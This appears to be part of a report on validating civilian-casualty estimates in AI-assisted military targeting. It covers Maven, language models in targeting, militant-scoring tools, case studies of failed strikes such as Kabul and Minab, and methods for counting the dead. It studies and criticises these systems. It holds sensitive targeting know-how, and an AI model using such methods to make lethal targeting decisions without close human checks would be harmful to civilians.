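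If three quarters of the neighbors had left, for example, the estimate would have been four. Even if none had left, it would have been only 16, because the calculation starts with prewar residents and doesn't count relatives who have since moved into the house. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so an officer who tried to trace the family's phones individually might have found no sign of anyone. These figures are a reconstruction, and the officers who planned the strike may have used a different estimate.

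The prewar numbers may also have been wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures for all 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, but the figures resembled press descriptions of the system that monitored evacuations.

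From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise, two US officials told Kingsley. Analysts in the Israeli Air Force also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a reply to the Times, the IDF (2025) called it "partial and flawed" and said they relied on neighborhood evacuation rates occasionally. They claimed "high accuracy rates" for their methods of assessing harm but gave no figures. They also said that forces used visual surveillance and other precautions when feasible, but acknowledged that officers had lacked the time or resources for some measures in certain phases of the war. In an earlier statement, the IDF (2024) said that their procedures require an individual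 assessment of each strike, using all reasonably available information.

Both accounts could be partly right, because an officer can assess each strike individually and still take the number of occupants from a rate for the whole neighborhood. Without a definition, it's hard to know what the claimed accuracy refers to. The method might estimate the population of a sector fairly accurately but the number of people in one house poorly, and only its accuracy for single houses would help a commander much in judging a strike on one.

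Officers also had better methods for some targets. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or tried to trace the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. The NZ Herald cites two people who said the estimates combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. Units may well have worked differently, so a validator should record which method produced each estimate and score the methods separately, because one method could fail badly even if the average is good.

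### Whether the people are civilians

Software can count people correctly and still get the number of civilians wrong. If it counts ten people at a house and labels four as fighters, it will estimate six civilians. If all ten are civilians, the estimate is four too low, and the four mislabeled people may become targets.

Some systems, reportedly including Israel's Lavender, score people on signs of links to an armed group. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit that describes a system of this kind. The signs it could use include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phone or address, though civilians displaced by war may also change both several times.

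The training data can make it hard to measure how often a tool mislabels civilians as militants. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli officer described a tool trained on a set of suspected militants and a much larger set of unlabeled people to find those in the larger set who resemble the suspects. If nobody has confirmed which of the unlabeled people are civilians, developers cannot directly count these errors. A validator would need a separate group of people whose status is known and who resemble the people the tool rates in practice.

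The estimate also depends on how the software counts people it can't classify. They belong in the civilian count under the US presumption that people are protected unless information indicates otherwise. If the software leaves them out, the estimate will tend to fall when the video gets worse.

### Whether the scene has changed

Lewis and Ilachinski describe a collateral damage estimate as a snapshot. They found no standard tool for checking whether anything relevant had changed between the estimate and the strike. Eight officers told Kingsley that several hours often passed between the two in Gaza. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

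One of Lewis and Ilachinski's proposals is software that warns a drone crew when someone enters the area around a target. Crews often zoom in on the target just before an attack and so lose sight of people approaching from the side. The software could keep watching the wider area. Failure to detect people and vehicles moving into the area was among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations, so the potential benefit is large. But an alert helps only while the crew can still call off the attack or steer the weapon away, so a validator should count a later alert as a failure even if it is correct.

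They also propose comparing the images behind the estimate with newer ones taken for the strike. An extra vehicle beside a building, for example, could mean that visitors have arrived, though visitors on foot might leave no such sign. Finding no change also leaves any mistake in the original estimate uncorrected. If the 52 people were already in the Malaka house when the first image was taken, a second image might have looked the same.

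Two further proposals mainly address misidentification. One would warn when a vehicle under surveillance may no longer be the one analysts first identified. The other would recognize protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which operators can overlook while concentrating on a threat or watching through an infrared camera. Australian forces have run field experiments on symbol recognition, but it would do little for unmarked buildings such as apartment houses.

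Lewis and Ilachinski drew on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm. That analysis is good evidence that the problems are common, but it doesn't show how well the software would work.

### Maven's civilian layer and language models

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has developed a civilian environment layer for Maven. The layer adds information about civilians to commanders' shared map and supports targeting, intelligence and planning. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center also built a prototype AI assistant by giving AskSage, the Army's AI platform, its own reference material on civilian harm.

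In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a pilot version of the assistant connected to Maven cut the time that civil affairs staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The department reported no figure for accuracy. The staff may have checked the same information faster or checked less of it. To find out, a validator would need to know how many wrong entries they caught with and without the assistant.

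The layer also needs people to keep it current. The center's staff fell from about 40 to nine during fiscal year 2025.

Language models have since become part of Maven's work in combat. In a sworn statement reported in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used xAI's model Grok to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of combat in Iran. The government filed the statement to support its effort to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Grok's data centers, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance. Stanley's numbers don't show whether Grok helped estimate the risk to civilians.

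Maven previously ran on Anthropic's model Claude, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. A change of model matters for validation because a test of one model's summaries is weak evidence about another's. The record of each estimate should therefore include the model and version, the instructions it received and the documents it could search.

Just Security warns that language models sometimes invent facts or citations. Omissions may be harder to notice. Suppose the folder on a house contains a month-old note that it is empty, a drone log from this morning with nobody visible, and a neighbor's report from last night that two families have moved in. A summary that reads "no civilians observed" contains no invented fact, but it leaves out the most important report. A validator has to trace each statement in the summary back to a document, then read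 the documents for facts about civilians that the summary left out. The second check takes longer, and a reviewer who sees only the summary can't do it.

### A model for attacks on AI systems

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models collateral damage from attacks on an enemy's AI systems. Its worked example concerns harm to civilian services that share data or computers with those systems, and doesn't count people in buildings.

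The model is an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, with rules for drawing conclusions. If the target's data quality scores 0.5 or less, one rule flags an attack that would cause collateral damage. Another calls for measures to reduce the harm when its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe."

Maathuis and Cools test the rules on an invented cyberattack against an enemy decision-support system that shares infrastructure with civilian emergency services. The data quality is 0.45, the probability of harm is 0.81 and the severity is "severe," so both rules apply. One possible response is to delay deploying the malware until the civilian systems can run separately.

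A reviewer can trace this advice to particular rules and numbers, which is much harder with a language model's summary. But the rules do not check the 0.81 that staff entered. If staff had entered 0.70, the second rule would not have applied. Maathuis and Cools did not compare the model with real outcomes, and anyone who does will also have to test the source of the probabilities.

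## Sorting past estimation failures by cause

A forecast of civilian harm can be wrong because planners mistook what they were attacking, missed people who were there, or set off something they hadn't allowed for. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a better population density table would not have protected pupils whose school was on a target list as a naval building. A validator who groups all failures together can calculate an error rate but can't tell which step to fix.

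Inquiries and reporters have documented five strikes well enough to sort them, though one remains in dispute.

| Strike | What planners believed | What was true | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 | A night attack on a bomb factory would kill no civilians | Stored explosives wrecked the district around it | Forecast of physical effects, made worse by a poor presence estimate |
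| Mosul al-Jadidah, Iraq, March 2017 | The building held two snipers and no known civilians | More than 100 people were sheltering inside | Presence estimate, and by the official account also physical effects |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | A van was a threat to US troops | Disputed | Unresolved |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, August 2021 | A car carried a bomb, with no civilians nearby | The car belonged to an aid worker's household, and children were there | Identification and presence estimate |
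| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | The building was part of a naval base | It was an elementary school | Identification, reportedly from outdated data |

Most of the strikes have more than one entry in the last column. If a validator has to pick a single cause for each strike, the totals will depend on which causes they pick, so it is better to record every failure that contributed.

### Hawija: explosives the estimate left out

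On the night of June 2, 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where the Islamic State built car bombs. The planners had identified the factory correctly, and they expected a night attack to kill no civilians. But the explosives inside went off and wrecked much of the surrounding district. The Dutch defense ministry later estimated that about 70 people died, including both fighters and civilians. Researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi organization Al-Ghad counted at least 85 civilians killed.

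The formal method excludes secondary explosions, which is reasonable when nobody knows that a cache exists. At a bomb factory, though, planners knew there would be explosives and were unsure only of the amount. Excluding secondary explosions meant treating that amount as zero, when even a rough range would have given the commander more information.

The planners also misjudged who lived nearby. According to Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation of Pentagon records for the New York Times, they listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern, although displaced families had moved into buildings around the factory. Either mistake alone would have done less harm. Without the secondary explosion, the blast would probably not have reached most of the families, and in an empty district the explosion would have destroyed mainly buildings.

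A Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence and had little ability of its own to check it. The commission also criticized the defense ministry for later giving parliament incomplete information. A Dutch officer had the power to veto the strike but had few other sources for judging the American information, so the officer's approval added little evidence that the estimate was right.

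### Mosul al-Jadidah: people nobody saw

In the 2017 strike on two snipers in west Mosul, planners expected the bomb to damage only part of an upper floor. They did not know that a crowd of neighbors had taken shelter in the building. The US military's inquiry counted 101 civilians killed in the building and four next door, and could not account for another 36 people whom witnesses had reported there.

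The estimate of civilian presence failed because clouds had blocked video surveillance, and the lack of any report of civilians then counted in practice as a report that none were there.

The inquiry attributed the collapse to explosives that the Islamic State had placed in the building. Investigators found residue from explosives that the American bomb didn't contain, and their engineers calculated that the bomb alone could not have brought the building down. Some residents and rescuers rejected this account and said they knew of no explosives in the building.

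The presence estimate was wrong whichever account is right, but the dispute affects how a validator scores the forecast of the bomb's effects. If the inquiry is right, that forecast was roughly accurate, and two things that nobody knew of combined to kill more than 100 people. If the residents are right, the planners also badly underestimated the weapon's effects, which is a much more worrying error because it would recur in other strikes.

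### Kabul: a wrong idea that survived eight hours of video

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Analysts believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car held water. The crew fired a missile when he pulled into his family's courtyard. The military had judged with "reasonable certainty" that no civilians would be harmed, but the strike killed ten, including seven children.

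The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Once analysts suspected the car, an ordinary day of errands looked to them like preparation for a bombing. The crew in Mosul had too little video, but in this case another eight hours of video might only have made the analysts more confident in their suspicion.

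Said also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought an observer could easily have missed the child in real time. The strike therefore involved a second failure, which the misidentification of Ahmadi tends to hide. The forecast of no civilian casualties would have been wrong even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, because nine other people were in the courtyard.

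The inspector general's recommendations followed this division. One was to have someone in the strike cell argue against the identification, a practice known as red-teaming. Another was to review how crews check for civilians, particularly children, before they fire. A validator could test the two separately by counting how often the red team stops a mistaken strike and how often the checks find civilians who are present.

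### Barisha: a claim the military rejected

During the October 2019 raid that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US aircraft fired on a van near Barisha in northwestern Syria, killing two men and badly injuring a third. Maven had reportedly flagged the vehicle. The survivor told NPR that the men were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim that they were civilians and said the van had driven toward its forces and failed to stop after warning shots.

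If the survivor is right, this was a misidentification that involved AI. The public accounts don't establish what "flagged" meant. The software may have correctly reported a moving vehicle near the landing site, which people then wrongly judged hostile, or it may have made the mistake itself by labeling the vehicle a threat. The Barisha case therefore can't yet count as evidence about Maven's accuracy.

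A validator also should not drop disputed cases. Suppose a review of 20 strikes finds three clear misidentifications and two disputed ones. The misidentification rate is 15% if the military is right about both disputed cases and 25% if it is wrong about both, and an honest report would give that range. A military that counts every rejected claim as a success will always get the lower figure, whatever the quality of its inquiries.

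### Minab: an entry that was ten years old

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab at about 11:20 a.m. Teachers had just begun to send the children home. Airwars (2026) reports an Iranian prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and matched almost all the names to independent sources. Munitions experts identified the remnants as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile.

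The school building once belonged to the neighboring Revolutionary Guard navy base. A Xinhua report by Yuan (2026), summarizing a CNN investigation, describes how the site changed. Satellite images from 2013 show the base and the school in one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, shows many people apparently playing in the yard. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Reuters found the school's website and its entry in a local business listing.

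No collateral damage estimate for the strike is public. If the planners' file listed the building as military, they would have expected naval personnel inside and, under the formal method, would have had no reason to count them as civilians. Their estimate of civilian casualties could then have been close to zero even if they did every step correctly.

At least one person, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached the people who planned the strike, because the systems involved didn't share information. Senator Tim Kaine raised the analyst's concern in a July letter to the Secretary of Defense and asked about the lists of targets selected before the war (Kaine, 2026).

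The military's two target databases also carried a more general warning that staff had to update the entries on Iran before using them. Yuan reports that Pentagon leaders pressed for targets in the last days before the war, and that analysts used the time they had on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, stayed as they were. Two people told CNN, in a story carried by the Californian station KEYT, that senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency".

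The identification failed at several points, which need different fixes. The database held an old label, the analyst's correction didn't reach it, and commanders overrode the instruction to update. Better links between systems might have brought the 2019 note to the planners, but they would have helped less with the commanders' decision to proceed, since the commanders already knew the data were old.

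The form of the warning may have mattered too. A notice that applies to every target in a country doesn't show which entries are dangerous, so a commander in a hurry can either delay the whole list or ignore the notice. A specific warning, such as "last observed in 2013, boundary wall added since", would have been much harder to ignore. A validator could also check whether entries with such warnings turn out wrong more often than the others.

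Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Feasibility depends on circumstances, so time pressure is the obvious defense. That defense is weaker here than it would be for an urgent strike, because the building was a fixed target and nobody has publicly explained why it had to be hit on the first day.

### Where the Minab investigation stands

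O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. One of them told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By March 11, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. President Trump has said that Iran was probably responsible.

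Investigators from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then took over. They submitted their findings in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Yet on May 19 Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was still under way but nearing its end. He also said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base. An official told CNN that the delay after April was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

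Meanwhile, the military skipped a step that would have been useful for validation. In the third of the three stages of a normal strike assessment, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July. CNN's sources said that Central Command had also restricted interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two couldn't run together. One of CNN's sources said they could have.

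In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, which were held on November 3. As of early October, Airwars still listed no deaths as conceded by the United States.

### What AI did at Minab, and what is guesswork

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The system combined intelligence, found the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to carry out the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame for the mistake at the school. Their conclusions are not public.

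The mistaken label did not come from a language model, because it was in place years before such models entered Maven. The building was part of the base until some time between 2013 and 2016, and the 2019 note shows that the military's classification was already wrong by then. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the campaign, who said the site was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

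Reports differ on how much the software did with that list. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Both accounts can be true if "suggested" means picking and ranking sites that were already in the database. In that case, software may have moved the school up the list without assessing what the building was.

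Some critics blame the system's speed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers now have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. This is plausible and fits the reports of pressure before the war, but those reports describe leaders demanding targets, which they could have done without AI. To separate the effects of the system's speed from those of pressure from leaders, an investigator would need the record for this target, showing when it entered the plan, what ranked it, whether the screen showed the warning, and how long each reviewer spent on it.

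Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI would probably have caught the error. Human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. Comparing the images from 2013 and 2025 would very likely have revealed the fence and the new entrance. But a reviewer has to be suspicious before requesting the comparison, and anyone who saw only the current image and the old label had little reason to be. An analyst had found the changes without AI in 2019, but that did not prevent the error.

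Larry Lewis of CNA told O'Connor that, in his experience, casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military already does. The public evidence on Minab shows little more than that people made a false assumption long ago and it went unchallenged. Whether software contributed is unknown.

### How common each cause is

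Five famous strikes can't show how often each type of failure happens, because inquiries focus on the worst cases. Evidence from larger sets of strikes is inconsistent.

A 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that most civilian casualty incidents result from misidentification, but they published no data to support this. Khan's investigation for the New York Times drew on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, in which the military attributed only about 4% of cases to misidentification. Khan and colleagues also visited about 100 of the strike sites and found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents there and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

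The gap between 4% and 17% is probably due in large part to how the military investigated. Its assessors almost never visited a site or interviewed survivors. They relied largely on the same kind of video and intelligence that had led to the strike, in which a family mistaken for fighters still looks like fighters. Missed occupants can be easier to find in this material, because video sometimes shows people running out of a building after the first explosion. The 17% figure is also uncertain, because the sites that reporters could reach were not a random sample.

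Reconciling either figure with "most" is harder. The instruction came out in 2015, so the feedback behind the remark must have come largely from earlier wars, in which ground patrols and isolated compounds played a larger part. In the bombing of Mosul and Raqqa, a crew could correctly identify fighters on a roof without knowing that families were in the basement. The mix of causes probably depends on the kind of war, so validators should check whether a rate from one campaign applies to another before using it there.

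In Khan's figures, misidentifications made up 17% of incidents but nearly a third of the casualties, so the average misidentification hurt more than twice as many people as the average for other incidents. This makes sense because planners try to limit the damage when they know civilians are near a target, but take no such care with the people in a building they believe is full of fighters.

RAND's 2022 study of the battle for Raqqa traced much of the civilian harm to decisions about the whole campaign, which don't appear in the file of any single strike. The coalition and its Syrian partners surrounded the city, which left civilians with few safe ways out. Because the United States had few troops near the front, it relied heavily on air strikes and artillery and saw less of what was happening on the ground. A validator who reviewed the strikes one at a time might write "unseen occupants"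 dozens of times without noticing their shared cause. A classification therefore needs an entry for causes in the campaign as well as one for causes in the strike.

### Why a perfect collateral estimate can miss most of the risk

The collateral damage estimate starts from a correctly identified target, so it covers only part of the risk that a strike poses. The whole can be written as:

> Total expected harm = (1 − q)C + qM

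Here q is the chance that the target is misidentified. C is the average number of civilian casualties if the target is correctly identified, and M is the average if it is not, including everyone in the building or vehicle whom planners mistook for military. The first term is the collateral risk, and the second is the risk from misidentification.

Suppose q = 0.05, C = 0.2 and M = 6, which are invented but not extreme values. The collateral term is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and the misidentification term is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, for a total of 0.49 casualties per strike. Over 1,000 strikes, 950 hit the right target and cause 190 casualties, while 50 hit the wrong one and cause 300.

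Now suppose the collateral estimates are perfect, so that the analysts' forecasts average exactly 0.2 casualties per strike. Over the 1,000 strikes, they predict 200 casualties, but 490 occur. The force can truthfully report that its method is accurate whenever the target is right, even though civilians suffer almost two and a half times the harm forecast to commanders.

Misidentification can account for most of the expected casualties even when it is uncommon. The two terms are equal when q = C ÷ (C + M), which here is 0.2 ÷ 6.2, or about 3%, and above that misidentification contributes more. Even rarer mistakes matter if they would harm enough people. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a building is really a school with 150 people in it adds 0.15 expected casualties, about three-quarters of the collateral term.

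Unseen occupants and secondary explosions belong in C. In Hawija the target was correct, but the true C was far higher than the analysts estimated. In Minab the file may have contained a sound estimate of C for a naval building, but the children belong in M. The Kabul strike also belongs in the second term, although the missed child shows that the estimate of C would have been wrong as well.

The hard part is finding q, the share of all strikes that involve misidentification. The 17% from Khan's site visits is the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification, which can be much higher than q. Suppose a strike on a wrong target harms civilians 80% of the time and a strike on a right one 10% of the time. If 25 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, 20 of them cause harm, as do about 98 of the other 975. Misidentification then accounts for 17% of the harmful incidents, although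 q is only 2.5%. Measuring q directly requires checking what was really at the site in a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about.

q also varies between targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets have recent checks and a 1% chance of being wrong, while the other 100 rest on old entries and have a 41% chance. The average is still 5%, but 41 of the 50 mistakes are among the old entries. If staff rechecked only those 100 and removed every wrong one, expected casualties would fall from 490 to 244, with no change to the collateral estimates for the remaining strikes.

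## Establishing who was actually harmed

Validators cannot score a forecast of three casualties until they know how many people the strike killed and injured. The attacking military looks for casualties mostly from the air, while outside groups rely on local people's posts, photographs and accounts. Both miss people, so a validator who treats either count as complete will usually think the estimates were more accurate than they were.

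The harm counted must also be the kind that was forecast. A collateral damage estimate covers people whom the weapon itself kills or injures. *Tracking Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, 2025) also describes indirect harm that can last for years, such as the loss of health care. A review of a whole campaign should count deaths from indirect harm, but a validator scoring a casualty estimate should leave them out because the analysts never tried to predict them.

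### What the attacking force can see

The earliest evidence is usually video from the aircraft that fired, or from a drone nearby. It may show people running from a building or lying in the street, but it won't show how many were inside when the roof collapsed. The aircraft may also leave before neighbors have dug anyone out.

Staff then make the combat assessment. Its first two stages cover the physical damage and whether the target can still function, and the third is the intelligence review that the military skipped after Minab. Staff can often tell the commander whether the attack worked without knowing who was in the apartment upstairs. RAND's *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* reports that the military has sometimes treated accounting for the harm afterwards as secondary.

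Other evidence arrives later, and much of it comes from outside the military.

| Source | What it can establish | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | That a building fell, and who was moving outside | People indoors, and people who die later |
| Satellite images | Damage, and sometimes new graves | Nearly all individual casualties |
| Hospital and morgue records | Names, ages and injuries | People whom nobody brought in |
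| Local news and social media | Names, photographs, a rough time and place | People in remote areas or communication blackouts |
| Site visits and interviews | Who was there and who is missing | Families who fled, or who died together |

People under rubble are the hardest to count because they can be missing from every row of this table. If the 36 people investigators could not account for in Mosul al-Jadidah all died there, the true toll was about a third higher than the official 105. A strike that collapses a building tends to kill more people and bury more of them, so the records are probably least complete for the strikes where a low estimate is most harmful.

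### The civilian harm assessment

When someone reports harm, the US military can open a civilian harm assessment. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the steps.

A regional command's civilian harm assessment cell receives the report, which may come from a pilot, a journalist, an aid group or a relative. The cell needs a date, a time and a specific location. It also needs some indication that the incident hurt people or damaged property, and that US forces may have caused it. If any of this is missing, staff try to get it from the source.

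The cell's staff then do an initial review, looking for US operations near that place and time. If they find none, they may recommend closing the case. A relative who gives the wrong evening, or names the nearest town instead of the village, could lose a valid claim at this step. The department therefore tells staff to search suitably wide areas and periods. A validator could test the search by taking known strikes, shifting their times by a few hours or their locations by a few miles, and counting how many the staff still find.

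If the case goes ahead, people who were not directly involved in the strike examine the video, plans, intelligence and outside reports, and sometimes interview witnesses. The commander can approve their findings, send them back or order a fuller investigation. New information can reopen a case years later. In its report on 2025, the department added eight civilians killed in a ground operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018.

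Assessors record civilian casualties when they judge them "more likely than not", meaning the evidence for them outweighs the evidence against. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to acknowledge harm, but it can distort the scoring of an AI's estimates. Suppose there are 20 strikes, each with a 40% chance of having killed five civilians. On average, eight of the strikes would have done so, killing 40 civilians. None of the 20 meets the standard, so assessors record no deaths. If the chance were 60% for each strike, they would record 100 deaths when the average is 60. Scoring would be better if assessors also recorded how likely they thought the harm was.

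The standard also applies only to whether the strike hurt at least one civilian. Assessors may be nearly certain of that and still be unsure whether 40 or 80 people died.

### How outside groups record deaths

Airwars searches local-language news and social media every day for claims of civilian harm. According to its *Methodology*, researchers archive the sources, name the dead where they can, and locate each incident as precisely as the evidence allows. They call a location exact only if images show the strike there. A report that a bomb hit a particular school isn't enough, because the bomb may have landed next door.

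They then grade the incident:

- **Confirmed:** an armed force has accepted responsibility.
- **Fair:** two or more credible sources report the harm, and the force was probably or certainly active nearby that day.
- **Weak:** there is only one source.
- **Contested:** sources disagree about who was responsible.
- **Discounted:** the dead were fighters, someone else was probably responsible, or the incident probably harmed no civilians.

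"Confirmed" describes what the attacker has admitted, not how good the evidence is. An incident with 40 names, photographs and death certificates can stay "fair" as long as the attacker denies it. For US actions in Yemen since 2009, Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* gives 443 to 642 civilian deaths from confirmed and fair incidents. US forces had confirmed 13 of those deaths before the Pentagon's report on 2025.

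The criteria for the grades also vary slightly between wars. In Gaza, local sources rarely name Israel as the attacker because they take it for granted, so Airwars grades a credible incident as "fair" if at least one source names an armed force. A validator who combines "fair" incidents from Gaza and Yemen is therefore mixing two standards of evidence.

Airwars acknowledges that it often can't verify claims further. In May 2026, it was also still analyzing some events from as far back as spring 2025 before adding them to its public archive, according to its *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026). If a validator scores a campaign within a few months, the outside count will probably still be rising.

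### 153 deaths or 238

In August 2026 the Department of War told Congress that US operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. All were casualties of three air strikes in Operation Rough Rider, the campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen from March 15 to May 6, 2025. Several outside groups counted civilian casualties from the same campaign, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

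The Yemeni organization Mwatana for Human Rights visited several sites and conducted 59 interviews for Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). It also collected weapon remnants and death certificates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Yemen Data Project uses news, social media and official records, and its *Methodology* calls for checking sources from opposing sides against each other when no independent reporting exists. Airwars analyzed hundreds of claims, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*. The conflict monitor ACLED had a lower count, though that figure comes secondhand from Yeni Yemen's *International Report*.

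| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Yeni Yemen, citing ACLED | 131 | not given |
| Department of War | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana, in Costs of War | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars, in Middle East Eye | at least 224 | not given |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 |

The Pentagon attributes such gaps to differences in information and method. Some outside groups rely heavily on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong, and none has the military's planning data or intelligence. Critics think the official number is too low. In The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), an unnamed government official called the figures "lowball numbers". The official also said that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

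Most of the gap probably comes from unfinished assessments. The two sides' counts can be close when they cover the same strike. For the attack on the fuel port at Ras Isa, the Pentagon gives 80 dead and 171 injured, while the Yemen Data Project gives 84 and 150. But as of February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and none of the deaths from those incidents are in the 153. If the outside groups' figures for the other two completed cases are also close to the official ones, then roughly 55 to 85 of the deaths they counted come from strikes still under assessment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) adds three open cases in Somalia, for a total of 18. A validator should leave open cases out of the score or give a range for them, rather than treat them as strikes without casualties.

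The Pentagon's evidence for the three finished cases was also weaker than Mwatana's in one respect. Its assessors used intelligence, images and public sources, but the unit involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. According to the Department of War, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence advised the assessors on which local groups to trust and planned to send people to help, but the campaign ended before it did.

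The official record also contains an error about the strike on a migrant detention center in Saada. The table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The year's total of 153 deaths matches the table, and other accounts also give 68 dead. Anyone who copied the numbers from the text would undercount the year's deaths by 21, or 14%.

Outside counts can't be treated as ground truth either, because they can differ widely. For the earlier, smaller US campaign in Yemen under President Biden, Mwatana counted five civilian deaths and the Yemen Data Project counted 21 over roughly the same period. The Pentagon has acknowledged none from 2024. A tool that predicted ten deaths for that campaign would appear to overestimate the harm by Mwatana's count and underestimate it by the Yemen Data Project's.

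Even the number of strikes is uncertain. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 in Rough Rider, while ACLED reportedly recorded 461. The US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria used "strike" for anything from one bomb on one vehicle to dozens of weapons on a group of buildings. If the estimates are per target and the record is per "strike", a validator must first match predictions to outcomes.

### Estimating the deaths nobody recorded

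The detection rate is the share of actual civilian deaths that a recording system captures. Investigators can estimate it by visiting a random sample of strike sites, including ones where nobody has reported harm. If they visit 100 of 1,000 sites and find that ten civilians died there, four of whom are in the official record, the detection rate in the sample is 40%.

This works if the sample is random and the investigators find nearly everyone who died. The sample isn't random if they can reach only the safer sites. They can miss deaths when survivors have moved away, when an armed group tells survivors what to say, or when a whole family died. Asking neighbors about each house's residents helps with the last problem, but less so where displaced families had arrived the week before. With only ten deaths in the sample, one missed family could change the rate a good deal.

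Where visits are impossible, researchers can compare lists of names made by different people. Suppose a hospital lists 60 people killed in a district and a neighborhood committee lists 50, and 30 names are on both lists. The hospital has recorded 30 of the committee's 50, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of everyone who died, the total is 100:

> Total deaths = (names on first list × names on second list) ÷ names on both lists = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

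The two lists together contain 80 different people, so about 20 are on neither.

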